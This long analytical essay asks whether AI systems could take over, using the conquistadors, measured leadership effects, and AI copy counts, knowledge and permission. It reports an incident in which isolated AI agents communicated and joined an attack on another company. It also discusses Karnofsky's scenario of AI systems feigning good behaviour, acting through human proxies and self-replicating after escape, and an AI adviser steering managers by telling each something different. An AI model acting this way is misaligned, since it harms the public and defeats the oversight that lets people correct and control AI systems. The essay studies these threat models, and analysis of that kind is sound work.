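Kokotajlo has a fair case that Cortés might have conquered Mexico without smallpox. The disease reached the Aztec capital in the autumn of 1520, after Cortés had won his most important allies, and it killed his Tlaxcalan allies as well as Aztecs. If 100,000 allies had faced 200,000 Aztecs and smallpox had killed a third of each side, the Aztecs would still have outnumbered the allies two to one. Kokotajlo thinks Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%.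 This is partly because he believes Cortés had already ruled Mexico through Moctezuma for several months, though the doubts about Moctezuma's arrest weaken that reason.

Historians dispute how many people the epidemic killed. Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that historians had greatly exaggerated the death toll, and Robert McCaa answered in 1995 that both Spanish sources and sources in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, describe a catastrophe. A crowded city under siege probably suffered more from the disease than the people besieging it. The disease also killed Moctezuma's successor within months, though Kokotajlo notes that the next emperor seemed just as competent.

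Peru is different. Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of Inca troops and setting off the civil war, and that Pizarro would have done as well against a smaller population that had fought the same war. This makes the civil war, a clear case of chaos and disruption, part of the explanation. Kokotajlo would have done better to keep the caveat for Peru and drop it for Mexico.

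In the century after the fighting, successive epidemics killed most of the native population of Mexico and Peru, which made it much harder to drive the Spaniards out. Kokotajlo predicted that he would find evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control. He reported that he probably hadn't, though he admitted he may have forgotten to look.

Kokotajlo's answer to all this is Afonso, because the Portuguese had no help from plague or, he says, from civil war. But Afonso did less than the essay claims. He took ports but did not overthrow the empires behind them. He failed to take Aden in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan, so the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea to rival traders. He did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515, and an attack on Calicut in 1510 was a disaster.

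The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that this was typical. In his account, Europeans had no general military advantage in Asia or Africa before the later eighteenth century. They expanded with small forces that relied on local allies and deferred to strong rulers on land, who often cared little about who controlled the sea. If he is right, the Portuguese won something valuable that their strongest neighbours weren't trying hard to keep. An AI system might do the same, for example by taking over a business that governments neglect, but that would fall far short of strategic dominance.

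### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied cherry-picking his cases, writing that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". That claim is wrong as a count of expeditions.

| Leader | Target | Spaniards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narváez, 1528 | Florida | About 300 marched inland | Four survived |
| Hernando de Soto, 1539–43 | What is now the south-eastern United States | Over 600 | About half died, de Soto among them, and they founded no colony |
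| Francisco de Montejo, 1527–35 | The Maya of Yucatán | A few hundred | Two failed campaigns; his son took much of the region in the 1540s |
| Pedro de Alvarado, 1534–35 | The northern Inca lands | About 500 | Crossed the Andes in snow, then found that rival Spaniards had got there first |

In Kokotajlo's short June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, someone asked about failures. He guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He added that the Americas had no other empires on the scale of the Aztecs and Incas.

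This is a reasonable defence against the charge of selection, since an expedition that never found an empire doesn't count as a failed conquest. He also concluded only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", which several failures don't refute. But de Soto's failure is informative. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, he had over three times as many men as Pizarro had started with, and he tried the same method of taking chiefs hostage. This got him food and porters, but each chief controlled only a small territory, and there was no empire to take over. The Maya were also divided among many small states, and they held out much longer than the Aztecs. Their last kingdom fell in 1697.

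Skill and steel weapons therefore helped conquerors most where they could take over an existing system of tribute and obedience. Seizing the ruler worked in Peru because people kept obeying him. It would work less well against a modern state, which would replace a kidnapped president within hours.

Cortés's fight with Narváez may be the best evidence in this story that skill mattered, because both sides had the same weapons and came from the same country. Narváez had about three times as many men at the battle, because Cortés had left 200 of his own in the capital. Cortés won over some of Narváez's men with gold beforehand, attacked at night and absorbed the rest. Narváez's expedition to Florida suggests that he was a poor commander, so a large difference in skill probably overcame a threefold difference in numbers. But this is a single fight, and Cortés took an enormous gamble.

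### When the conclusion gets stronger

Kokotajlo writes that if he is wrong and the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, "then the conclusion is even stronger". The idea is that a small force won without that advantage, so an AI system would need even less.

Removing cunning from the list of causes strengthens the conclusion that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger one without a great advantage in cunning, since the Spaniards would then have won with one fewer advantage. But it also removes the evidence that a modest advantage in cunning is enough. The return to skill in the earlier formula could then be close to zero.

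Something else must then have done the work, and an AI system would need its own version of it. Restall's candidates are disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, swords above all:

- If divisions did it, an AI system needs opponents who would prefer its help to peace with each other. These are easy to find.
- If steel did it, the system needs better weapons than its opponents, or control over people who have them. Kokotajlo thinks better software for existing weapons might do, such as targeting aids for rifles.
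- If disease did it, the system needs something that disables its opponents and spares its own side. A machine could not catch smallpox, but any humans working for it could.

Kokotajlo's remark holds for an AI system that already has such equivalents, but not for one whose only advantage is that it makes better choices, which is the kind of system the lower-bar reading is about. He also can't rule out that the Spaniards were mostly lucky. If they were, their conquests show that a takeover is possible but not that it is likely.

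### Recruiting the opponent's rivals

Kokotajlo's argument holds up best on alliances. In his talk, he described a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like a better bet than rival rulers. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else.

Recruiting allies turns skill into numbers very quickly. Cortés went from 500 fighters to 100,000 in about 25 months, which is equivalent to doubling his army roughly every three months, though in reality it grew in jumps as whole cities joined and shrank when some left. No sixteenth-century economy or population could grow nearly that fast. On the higher-bar reading, better strategy can't supply numbers. Cortés is a good counterexample, even if half the credit belongs to Tlaxcala.

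The method has limits. When a listener asked why nobody had conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next easier, Kokotajlo answered that large empires have more trouble communicating and holding together. Allies also have their own aims. The Kaqchikel Maya helped Alvarado conquer Guatemala, then rose against him, and according to Dyck they did so again between 1533 and 1535.

The conquerors did not keep what they won. The crown soon took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Afonso lost his post shortly before he died. Lasting power went to the Spanish and Portuguese states, which could send more ships and officials than any captain could. An AI system that copied Cortés might likewise win a war for some government or company and then find that its patron had more control over the result. Kokotajlo imagines the reverse, where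 a human faction with AI advisers defeats its rivals and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The Spanish cases don't show which outcome is more likely, though the advisers would need some control over the faction that Cortés never had over the king.

Warning would also make recruitment harder. Kokotajlo thinks that if the Aztecs had watched the Spaniards in the Caribbean for twenty years beforehand, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him. People today can read about both the conquistadors and AI takeover, so an AI system could not count on the surprise that helped Pizarro. But the Tlaxcalans had some warning, because they fought Cortés for weeks and knew he was dangerous. They still joined him because they had been fighting the Aztecs for much longer.

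## What greater ability is worth among humans

Cortés and the Aztecs differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate the value of his skill. Rivals who share a culture and technology make a cleaner comparison, because more of the difference in their results should come from ability. Researchers have compared generals, national leaders and people who seek office.

### Generals

One way to measure a general's effect is to replace him and change nothing else. *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates* (Wagstaff, 2017) describes a study by Wagstaff and Dan Reiter of American and German divisions in North Africa, the Mediterranean and Western Europe from 1941 to 1945. Poor results in battle sped up a general's removal. When an army fired a general for poor performance, his division improved.

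Since the division kept most of its soldiers and weapons, the new general is a plausible cause of the improvement. But a division usually gets a new general after an unusually bad period, which is partly bad luck, so it would probably have improved a little anyway. The comparison also covers only failing generals and their replacements, so it can't show what a brilliant general adds over an ordinary one. Wagstaff found that removing generals from American divisions in Vietnam did little to improve results. One possible reason is that the army judged success there by relative casualties, which may be a worse measure of a general's performance than territory gained.

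Bad generals can waste large advantages. In 1758 James Abercrombie attacked the French at Fort Ticonderoga with about five times as many troops, but he sent them straight at the fortifications without proper artillery support and lost badly. The fortifications also strengthened the French, so his real advantage was smaller than five to one.

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to measure the quality of whole armies. He calculated each side's strength from its numbers, weapons and position, used this to predict the result, and attributed any difference between the predicted and actual results to combat effectiveness. For the Second World War, he concluded that 100 German soldiers were as effective as about 120 British or American soldiers. The historian John Sloan Brown objected that Dupuy's sample contained too many elite German divisions.

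Even if Dupuy's figure is right, it covers everything his model left out, including training, morale and junior officers, so it doesn't show what the generals contributed. According to a discussion under the Dupuy Institute's *Command and Combat Effectiveness* (2017), Dupuy doubted that anyone could measure such individual qualities. One participant suggested that command may affect results only when commanders are exceptionally good or bad, because most are of middling competence. Wagstaff warns that later reviewers found most of the codings wrong in a widely used battle database from Dupuy's research organisation.

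### Napoleon

The Duke of Wellington used to say that Napoleon's presence on the field was worth 40,000 men. Adding that many to the roughly 72,000 men Napoleon had at Waterloo would have made his army about one and a half times as large. Wellington later admitted that he had been speaking loosely. He partly meant that Napoleon also ruled France and could use the whole country's resources, which a rival general could not.

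In 2017 Ethan Arsht ranked generals by wins above replacement, a statistic from baseball. He estimated how often an average general would have won with the same forces, and compared that with each general's actual record. Napoleon won 38 of his 43 listed battles, about 17 more than an average general would have. His odds of winning were therefore 7.6 to 1, while an average general's would have been about even.

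Luck alone is a poor explanation for this record. Someone with a 50% chance in each battle would win at least 38 of 43 about once in eight million tries, and Arsht's data covered only several thousand generals.

The data are rough, though. InsideHook's *The Greatest Tactical General in History by the Numbers* reports that Arsht took his battles from a Wikipedia list that includes only nine for Alexander the Great, while another Wikipedia page lists more than 20. Arsht also left out terrain, and his method credits Napoleon with any other strengths of the French armies, such as their organisation and experience.

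Napoleon also lost the war. In 1813 his enemies agreed to avoid battles against armies he led himself where they could, and to attack his marshals instead. Their plan worked well enough to drive him out of Germany. His large advantage in battle was worth much less against opponents who recognised it and chose when to fight.

### Captains

The effects of leadership are easier to measure at lower ranks, where there are thousands of leaders to compare. In *Frontline Leadership*, Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025) followed 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War, who served in companies of about 100 men under a captain. They rated each captain by how few of his men deserted in weeks without fighting, then looked at what happened in 19 major battles.

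On the main day of a battle, a soldier's chance of deserting was 3.9% on average. It was 1.6 percentage points lower under a captain who was one standard deviation better, which is the gap between an average captain and one better than about 84% of captains if ability follows a bell curve. Captains' deaths in battle provided a further test because they forced unplanned changes of leader. When the new captain was better, desertions fell by about 7% in the next battle.

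This is good evidence that individuals matter, but it concerns holding a group together rather than strategy. Better captains and their men also died more often, probably because the captains led from the front.

Ferrara and colleagues also found that the army was no more likely to promote its better captains than its other captains, and that age, wealth, literacy and occupation before the war didn't predict who would be a good captain. If armies can't recognise ability even after watching it for months, able people will often stay in junior positions, and the link between ability and power will look weak even where ability is valuable.

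### National leaders

It is hard to tell whether good leaders cause economic growth, because growth also affects who leads. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

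If leaders didn't matter, economic growth should change no more after their deaths than at other times. According to *Do Leaders Matter?*, a Kellogg Insight article on the research, Jones and Olken examined 57 leaders' deaths and found that growth varied 31% more afterwards than they would normally expect. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

In *Leader Value Added*, William Easterly and Steven Pennings restate the result as a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. An economy that grows 1.5 points faster for ten years ends up about 16% larger than it otherwise would be. If the odds in a contest equal the ratio of resources (b = 1 in the earlier formula), that would raise a country's chance against an equal rival from 50% to about 54%. Fifty years of such leadership would make the economy about twice as large and raise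 the chance to 68%, but few leaders last that long, and their successors are on average no better than anyone else's.

It is much harder to identify the good leaders. According to NYU DRI's *Our Research*, Easterly and Pennings found that growth during a leader's time in office is mostly uninformative about that leader's contribution. As an invented example, suppose luck moves growth up or down by about 5 points a year and a leader stays for five years. Luck then moves the five-year average by about 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.5 points that separate a good leader from an average one. If growth averaged 3 points above normal, the best guess is that the leader contributed only about 0.9 points.

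Economic growth is also a poor measure of strategic skill. Mao Zedong came to power by winning a civil war from a very weak starting position, and China's economy grew much faster after he died than while he ruled. Judged by growth, he was a bad leader, but few people in the twentieth century were better at defeating opponents. Jones and Olken's result shows that it matters who leads a country, but the differences they measured reflect leaders' goals as well as their abilities.

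### Who gets power

Barak and Edelman argue that ability has diminishing returns in long-term strategy. Part of their evidence is that Swedish politicians and chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than doctors. The scores come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), in which Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked records of everyone who ran for national or municipal office to the tests the army gave almost all Swedish men at 18 or 19. The test data cover men born between 1951 and 1980.

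| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Average pay (thousand kronor a year) | Rise in the chance of having the job per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 | 1.5 times |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 | 1.8 times |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 | 1.8 times |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 | 2.0 times |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 | 2.3 times |
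| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 | 2.5 times |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 | 2.7 times |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 | 3.3 times |

The last column is calculated from the scores, assuming that the chance of having a job rises by the same factor with each standard deviation in score, and that scores within each job are as spread out as in the population. The factor is then e raised to the power of the average score. For members of parliament, it is e^0.7, or about 2.

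A man three standard deviations above average, who outscores more than 99% of men, would therefore be about eight times as likely as an average man to sit in parliament. But Sweden has only 349 members of parliament, about one for every 20,000 adults, so his chance would still be tiny.

The scores support Barak and Edelman only in part. Doctors may score highest mainly because medical schools select students by their grades, which would be little evidence of how useful high scores are in the job. Among chief executives, both scores and pay rise with firm size. Using similar Swedish records, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer found in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018) that chief executives of large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors. The chief executives were also taller and scored about half a standard deviation higher on non-cognitive traits, such as social maturity and emotional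 stability.

Dal Bó and colleagues also found that scores rise with political rank, from candidates who lost, to councillors, to mayors, to members of parliament. Politicians scored higher than their own siblings too, so family background doesn't explain the pattern. Ability therefore seems to help people gain power in Sweden, though not dramatically. The link is weaker among the highest offices, since mayors score slightly lower than ordinary members of parliament even though Swedes commonly see mayors as more influential.

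### Income and Mensa

Grace thinks that smarter people often fail to take control, and that money, allies and social standing can matter more. She notes that people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The economist Jay Zagorsky made a similar estimate in 2007, after adjusting for other factors. He found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth.

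The result on wealth is stronger evidence than the result on income against the view that weak human strategy lowers the bar for AI. Small advantages can compound, so if intelligence helped people build up resources, the smartest should have become much richer than others by middle age, when Zagorsky measured their wealth. But many people with high IQs would rather spend their money or do a job they enjoy than accumulate as much as possible.

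Some of Grace's other evidence is weaker. She points out that Mensa, a society for people with IQs in the top 2%, isn't a major force in the world. But only about 150,000 of the roughly 160 million people who would qualify are members, and people don't join it to seek power. She also observes that writers and actors, who display their intelligence, become rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world. But scientists don't keep most of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture only about 2%. Grace herself says the difference may come from winner-takes-all markets in entertainment.

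### Scores, skill and motive

Cognitive scores are only a rough guide to strategic skill. A 2016 review by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found that even in chess, a game of pure strategy, skill had a correlation of only about 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

A weak correlation between test scores and strategic skill would make the skill look less valuable than it is, so politicians' modest scores are compatible with a high return to skill. If skill, rather than the test score itself, gets people into parliament, and the correlation between them is 0.24, then members of parliament who score 0.7 standard deviations above average would have to be about 2.9 standard deviations above average in skill (0.7 ÷ 0.24). The chance of getting into parliament would then rise about 18-fold with each standard deviation of skill, instead of twofold. With a correlation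 of 0.5, it would rise fourfold.

This calculation is probably an overestimate, because test scores may help politicians in ways unrelated to strategy, such as learning a brief quickly. Members of parliament are unlikely to be 2.9 standard deviations above average at anything that most people practise. But we can't tell from the scores whether the right factor is two or ten.

Motive also affects who runs for office. Dal Bó and colleagues cite research suggesting that Swedes enter politics mainly because they care about policy or enjoy the company of people who do. Politicians already earned more than average before taking office, so many gave up other opportunities. If the cleverest people mostly prefer medicine, parliament will contain few of them, even if they would be good at winning elections. Nearly everyone who ran wanted office to some degree, so the rise in scores from losing candidates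 to members of parliament is better evidence that ability helps. Motive still affects that comparison, since some good councillors don't want to move to Stockholm.

### The narrow range of human ability

Humans may also be too similar in intelligence for contests between them to reveal how much it matters. In the earlier formula, the effect of skill on who wins depends on both the return to skill and how much skill varies. Suppose the return to skill is 10 and the return to resources is 1, but rivals rarely differ by more than 20% in skill, while one often has ten times the other's resources. A 20% lead in skill multiplies the odds of winning by about 6, and a tenfold lead in resources multiplies them by 10. Anyone looking at who wins would conclude that resources matter more, although doubling skill would multiply the odds by about 1,000.

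Grace disagrees that humans are nearly identical. She cites the 2,000-point gap between the best and worst chess players, which is large compared with most of the range she estimates for the gap between an amateur and a random mover. She adds that computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

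The wide spread of chess ratings is a good reason to doubt that all humans have about the same ability. But it doesn't show that ability matters little, because skill matters enormously in chess. A player rated 2,000 points above another is favored at odds of about 100,000 to 1. If people differed that much in strategic skill and strategy worked like chess, the best strategists would win nearly every contest. They don't, so either politics isn't like chess, or the people who compete for power are much closer in skill than the best and worst chess players.

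The people who compete for power are probably more alike in ability than people in general. The worst chess players don't enter the world championship, and the worst politicians don't run for president. The 350-point gap between grandmasters rated 2500 and 2850 gives the stronger player odds of only about 7.5 to 1. Wars and elections provide evidence only about the range of ability among serious contenders, which is much narrower than the range Grace cites.

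The chess figures also compare only humans, while the argument about AI concerns ability beyond the best human's. Nobody could have learned how much better than the best human a player could be by comparing humans with each other. The strongest chess programs are rated more than 700 points above the highest rating any human has achieved, about twice the gap between the two grandmasters, although the ratings come from separate lists and aren't strictly comparable.

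### How high the return to skill could be

Napoleon's record gives a rough range for the return to skill in battles. If he was twice as skilled as an average general, odds of 7.6 to 1 imply a return of about 3. If he was only 10% more skilled, they imply about 21. A return of 72, enough for a 10% lead to guarantee victory, would mean he was less than 3% better than average, which is hard to believe of someone who won so much more often than other generals. A return of zero is also hard to believe, given his record, the effect of replacing failing generals, and Jones and Olken's results.

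Greater ability probably helps less in gaining lasting power than in winning battles. Napoleon's enemies found ways around his skill, politicians need parties and voters, and Zagorsky found no sign that intelligence makes people wealthier. This evidence is too indirect for a numerical estimate.

Napoleon's lead over an average general can serve as a unit, which avoids having to decide what "twice as skilled" means. Each such lead multiplies the odds by 7.6. If b is 1, a side with a thousandth of its opponents' resources would need between three and four of these leads combined to reach even odds. If Wellington's figure of 40,000 men is closer to the truth, each lead is worth only about one and a half times the resources, and the side would need about 16 of them. A system only as good as Napoleon would be a very useful general for a country with a large army, but would have little chance with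 a thousandth of the resources.

Nobody knows whether three such leads above the best humans are possible in war or politics, let alone 16. Each further lead might be worth less than the one before. Barak and Edelman expect this for long-term plans, and luck limits what any strategist can win. Or each might be worth more, if an AI system could do things that no human strategist can, such as following every front of a war at once in detail. Someone who had only compared chimpanzees with each other might have found that the cleverer ones got a little more fruit and a slightly higher rank, and would have had no reason from those comparisons to think that a cleverer ape could build cities.

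## Whether AI systems could have numbers, institutions and time

An AI system that starts with a thousandth of its opponents' resources needs either far better strategy or more resources to dominate them. On the higher-bar reading, human dominance came from numbers, institutions, inherited knowledge and time, so that reading is reassuring only if AI systems can't get these things. AI systems could get some of them more easily than any animal can, while others depend on what people let AI systems do.

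### Numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity because there could be so many of them. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems would want to do this and would work together, and asks only whether they would succeed.

His calculation uses rough estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It concerns a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer:

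1. Training the system takes about 10^30 calculations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 calculations per second.
3. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run copies for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds in total, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and equal about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Karnofsky thinks the copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run, so their number could quickly reach the billions.

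The number of copies depends on how much computing power training the system takes compared with running one copy. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million of them. But Karnofsky also spreads the copies' work over a year. A developer that trained the system in three months and kept the machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, if the machines ran copies as efficiently as they had trained the system.

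Actual numbers are much smaller so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks step by step) working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, though it leaves out every agent run by Anthropic's customers and competitors. Growing from 30,000 to 300 million would take about 13 doublings, or 13 years at one doubling a year and a little over four years at one every four months.

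Because software doesn't sleep, 30,000 agents put in as many hours as 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. But agents can't yet replace people hour for hour. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates from its internal records that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured research fully autonomously. Karnofsky's argument requires copies that can do a whole job, which these agents can't yet do.

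Having many copies also helps only if they work together. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on a large scale during a test, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had arranged this, which is some evidence that large groups of agents can cooperate without human help. It is weaker evidence for the cooperation Karnofsky assumes, in which AI systems around the world share a goal and keep it secret. OpenAI paused some training after it discovered the attack, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

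Petter Holme, who studies networks, doubts that many agents together would be much cleverer than one. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), he notes that groups can also become stupid together, and that science already gets less from each additional researcher. He admits that nobody knows which tendency would be stronger among AI agents.

Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies, each also 60% accurate, all give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Extra copies are therefore more useful for dividing up work, such as searching a million documents, than for judging whether a plan is wise. A developer could get more varied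 answers by running several different models, though they would be harder to coordinate.

Grace accepts that enough AI labour could take over the world. She thinks AI systems with slightly more total ability than one von Neumann probably couldn't, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. But she points out that only the labour directed at taking power counts. If one copy in ten thousand worked on that and the rest did their assigned jobs, 30,000 of Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be trying to take power. His conclusion depends as much on nearly all the copies being on one side as on how many there are.

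### Inherited knowledge

In 2016 Levy argued that AI systems relying on processing power alone, without culture, were unlikely to outcompete humans. This may be right, and AlphaZero was such a system, since it started with only the rules of its games. But developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the systems that matter most today start with a large share of human culture.

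Levy considered this possibility and gave two reasons why it might not be enough. First, the world keeps changing, so a system that has learned everything in the libraries still has to develop new techniques as the old ones stop working. Karnofsky's population of copies could plausibly do that. Second, as Levy mentions in a note, some human know-how may be impossible to write down, so reading every book on sewing parkas may not be enough to learn to sew one.

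Grace gives the example of a factory, which contains the knowledge of the people who designed and built it. Its owner can use that knowledge without possessing it. The knowledge may never have been written down, so it may not be on the internet. People also pick up habits and customs by living among others who have them. Grace thinks AI systems could learn in these ways too if people gave them the same opportunities. Overall, she guesses that they would easily beat humans at extracting what humanity knows.

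The evidence for her guess is strongest where the knowledge is written down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce a published study's results using the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But few human activities are documented this completely.

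A separate Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, suggests that the agents still depend on human expertise. The agent does more good work when the worker understands the subject better. This may be because experienced workers supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why a company built its software in an odd way. Or they may give clearer instructions, an advantage that would disappear if the agents got better at asking questions.

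Software has one clear advantage over people in passing on skills, which is that a program can be copied exactly. In Henrich's formula for cultural change, learners fall short of the person they copy, and the hardest skill in the earlier example needed about 4,550 learners to survive. Exact copying removes the shortfall, so the skill would survive with a single copy of the program. If 4,550 copies varied as much as human learners do, their best performance would rise each generation by nine times that variation. Even if they varied only a tenth as much, because copies tend to think alike, it would still rise by 0.9 times the human variation, while the best performance of 4,550 human learners would stay the same.

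This advantage is smaller for anything an agent learns on the job. Other copies don't automatically know it, so the agent has to write it down or a developer has to train it into the next model. Written notes leave out some know-how, as they do when people write them, and training requires the developer's cooperation.

Levy also expects people to benefit from whatever AI systems discover, since rival groups have always copied each other's inventions. Grace argues that AI systems would usually sell their work rather than hoard it, so most of what they produce would become available to everyone. Both may be right about a new drug or a better battery. But an AI system that was hiding a plan would have no reason to publish it, and people can't learn much from a skill that exists only as billions of numbers in a neural network.

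### Ownership, trust and permission

Knowledge gives people power mostly through their place in society. As Grace says, a person's power varies enormously depending on whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. An AI system may have none of these advantages. If it can't own property, its earnings go to its owner, however much its work is worth.

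Grace argues that even under this arrangement, a system that writes advertisements could word them to slightly further its own goals as well. But this is a slow way to gain power, and the owner might notice.

She adds that people have good reasons not to trust AI systems with important jobs. A system with slightly wrong goals does slightly worse work, and even a system with the right goals is risky if nobody can verify them. Where trust matters, she expects people to prefer a human with good tools, unless the AI system is so much better that it is worth the risk.

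Companies are a useful comparison because they already have much of what an AI system would need. They own property, sign contracts, outlive their founders and direct thousands of people. Grace observes that they haven't taken over the world, even though their goals don't match everyone else's. The English East India Company came closest, ruling much of India with its own army until the British government took its territories away in 1858. Governments can usually control companies because companies depend on people who have other loyalties and can refuse orders. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI system would not depend on such people, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

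Karnofsky argues that AI systems could get around the ownership problem by finding people to act for them. These allies could rent servers and buy buildings in their own names, and the authorities might have trouble telling such a site from an ordinary business. He responds to the objection that people could switch the machines off by comparing AI systems to millions of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He says we would be worried about them even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

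The comparison leaves out the main difference, which is that people could cut the power to AI systems on Earth but not to the other planet. Karnofsky concedes that if people realised what was happening early enough, they could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. In his scenario, the AI systems therefore behave well for a long time, as people do before a revolution, and act only when they have somewhere safe to operate.

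In his view, keeping AI systems scarce would not remove the danger. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few AI systems and plenty of computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single system that escaped could make copies of itself wherever it could rent or break into servers. This would be much harder if sellers of computing power checked who their customers were.

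People are giving agents more freedom, but unevenly. The Decoder reports that the median stretch of work by Claude Code without human intervention stayed at about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take before they carry it out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion.

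### An AI strategist with human subordinates

An AI system might not need formal permission to act if people with permission followed its advice. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, studies this possibility with a model of a company in which an AI system sets strategy and human managers carry it out. For each decision, the strategist has either control, which means that it makes the choice itself, or influence, which means that it can only recommend. Managers follow a recommendation with some probability, which Gans calls agreement. The chance of a correct decision is then:

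under control: strategist's accuracy

under influence: agreement × strategist's accuracy + (1 − agreement) × manager's accuracy

In one of his examples, the AI strategist is right 90% of the time, the manager is right 60% of the time, and the manager agrees with the AI's advice 80% of the time. Decisions are correct 90% of the time if the AI makes them and 84% of the time if it only advises. Advice alone therefore gives four-fifths of the improvement that full authority would. If the manager agrees 40% of the time, advice gives two-fifths.

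Gans himself puts the value of advice in this example at only 53% of the value of control, because he values the advice a manager follows using the manager's confidence in it rather than the strategist's. This is hard to justify if the aim is to predict results, since a correct recommendation works just as well when the person carrying it out doubts it.

Gans's main conclusion is that an AI strategist needs formal authority least where its analysis is best. Where data are plentiful and results are easy to check, managers can see that its advice works and will follow it without being required to. In his invented example, managers agree with the AI system on supply chain decisions 85% of the time and with a human strategist 70% of the time. On entering a new market, they agree with the AI system 40% of the time and with the human 80%. Gans expects agreement to rise and the need for formal authority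 to fall as the AI system builds up a good record.

Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and says its assumptions extrapolate from stereotypes about what machines and people are good at. But his central point assumes only that people follow advisers who are usually right, which is plausible. If they do, withholding formal authority from AI systems offers less protection than it seems to, because an adviser whom managers nearly always obey already has most of the power.

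However, Gans's strategist has no goals beyond the company's, so managers have no reason to suspect it of using them for something else. If they began to suspect this, they would follow its advice much less often, and any large plan needs many people to go along with it. If a plan needs ten managers and each independently follows the advice 80% of the time, all ten do so only 11% of the time. At 95% each, all ten do so 60% of the time. An AI system using people against their own interests would have to keep their trust very high, as Karnofsky's patient systems do.

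An AI strategist may be unusually good at keeping people's cooperation. Gans notes that a chief executive can't meet the heads of marketing, operations and research at the same time, while an AI system could explain its reasoning to all of them at once. It could also tell each of them something different, although they might find out by talking to each other.

### Thinking time and waiting time

Humans took hundreds of thousands of years to become dominant. An AI system that starts with what humans have written down can skip most of that time. How long the remaining steps would take depends on what limits their speed.

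Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if only one part of a job gets faster, the other parts limit how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 60 days of thinking, 25 days of waiting for approval and 15 days of physical work. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes about 40 days, so the whole job is only about 2.5 times as fast.

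Programming already works like this. In 2025, programmers and their agents added about a billion changes to GitHub, the site that stores most of the world's software. By mid-2026 they were adding 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Anthropic, people now take longer to check code than Claude takes to write it. The Decoder describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process is limited in its overall effect by the parts that stay slow.

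Copies don't help with this kind of delay. Karnofsky's 300 million copies could do 300 million years of thinking in a year, but they would still have to wait a year for the result of a year-long experiment. Grace expects AI to make science extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main constraint. Medicine isn't one of them, because patients don't recover faster when researchers think faster.

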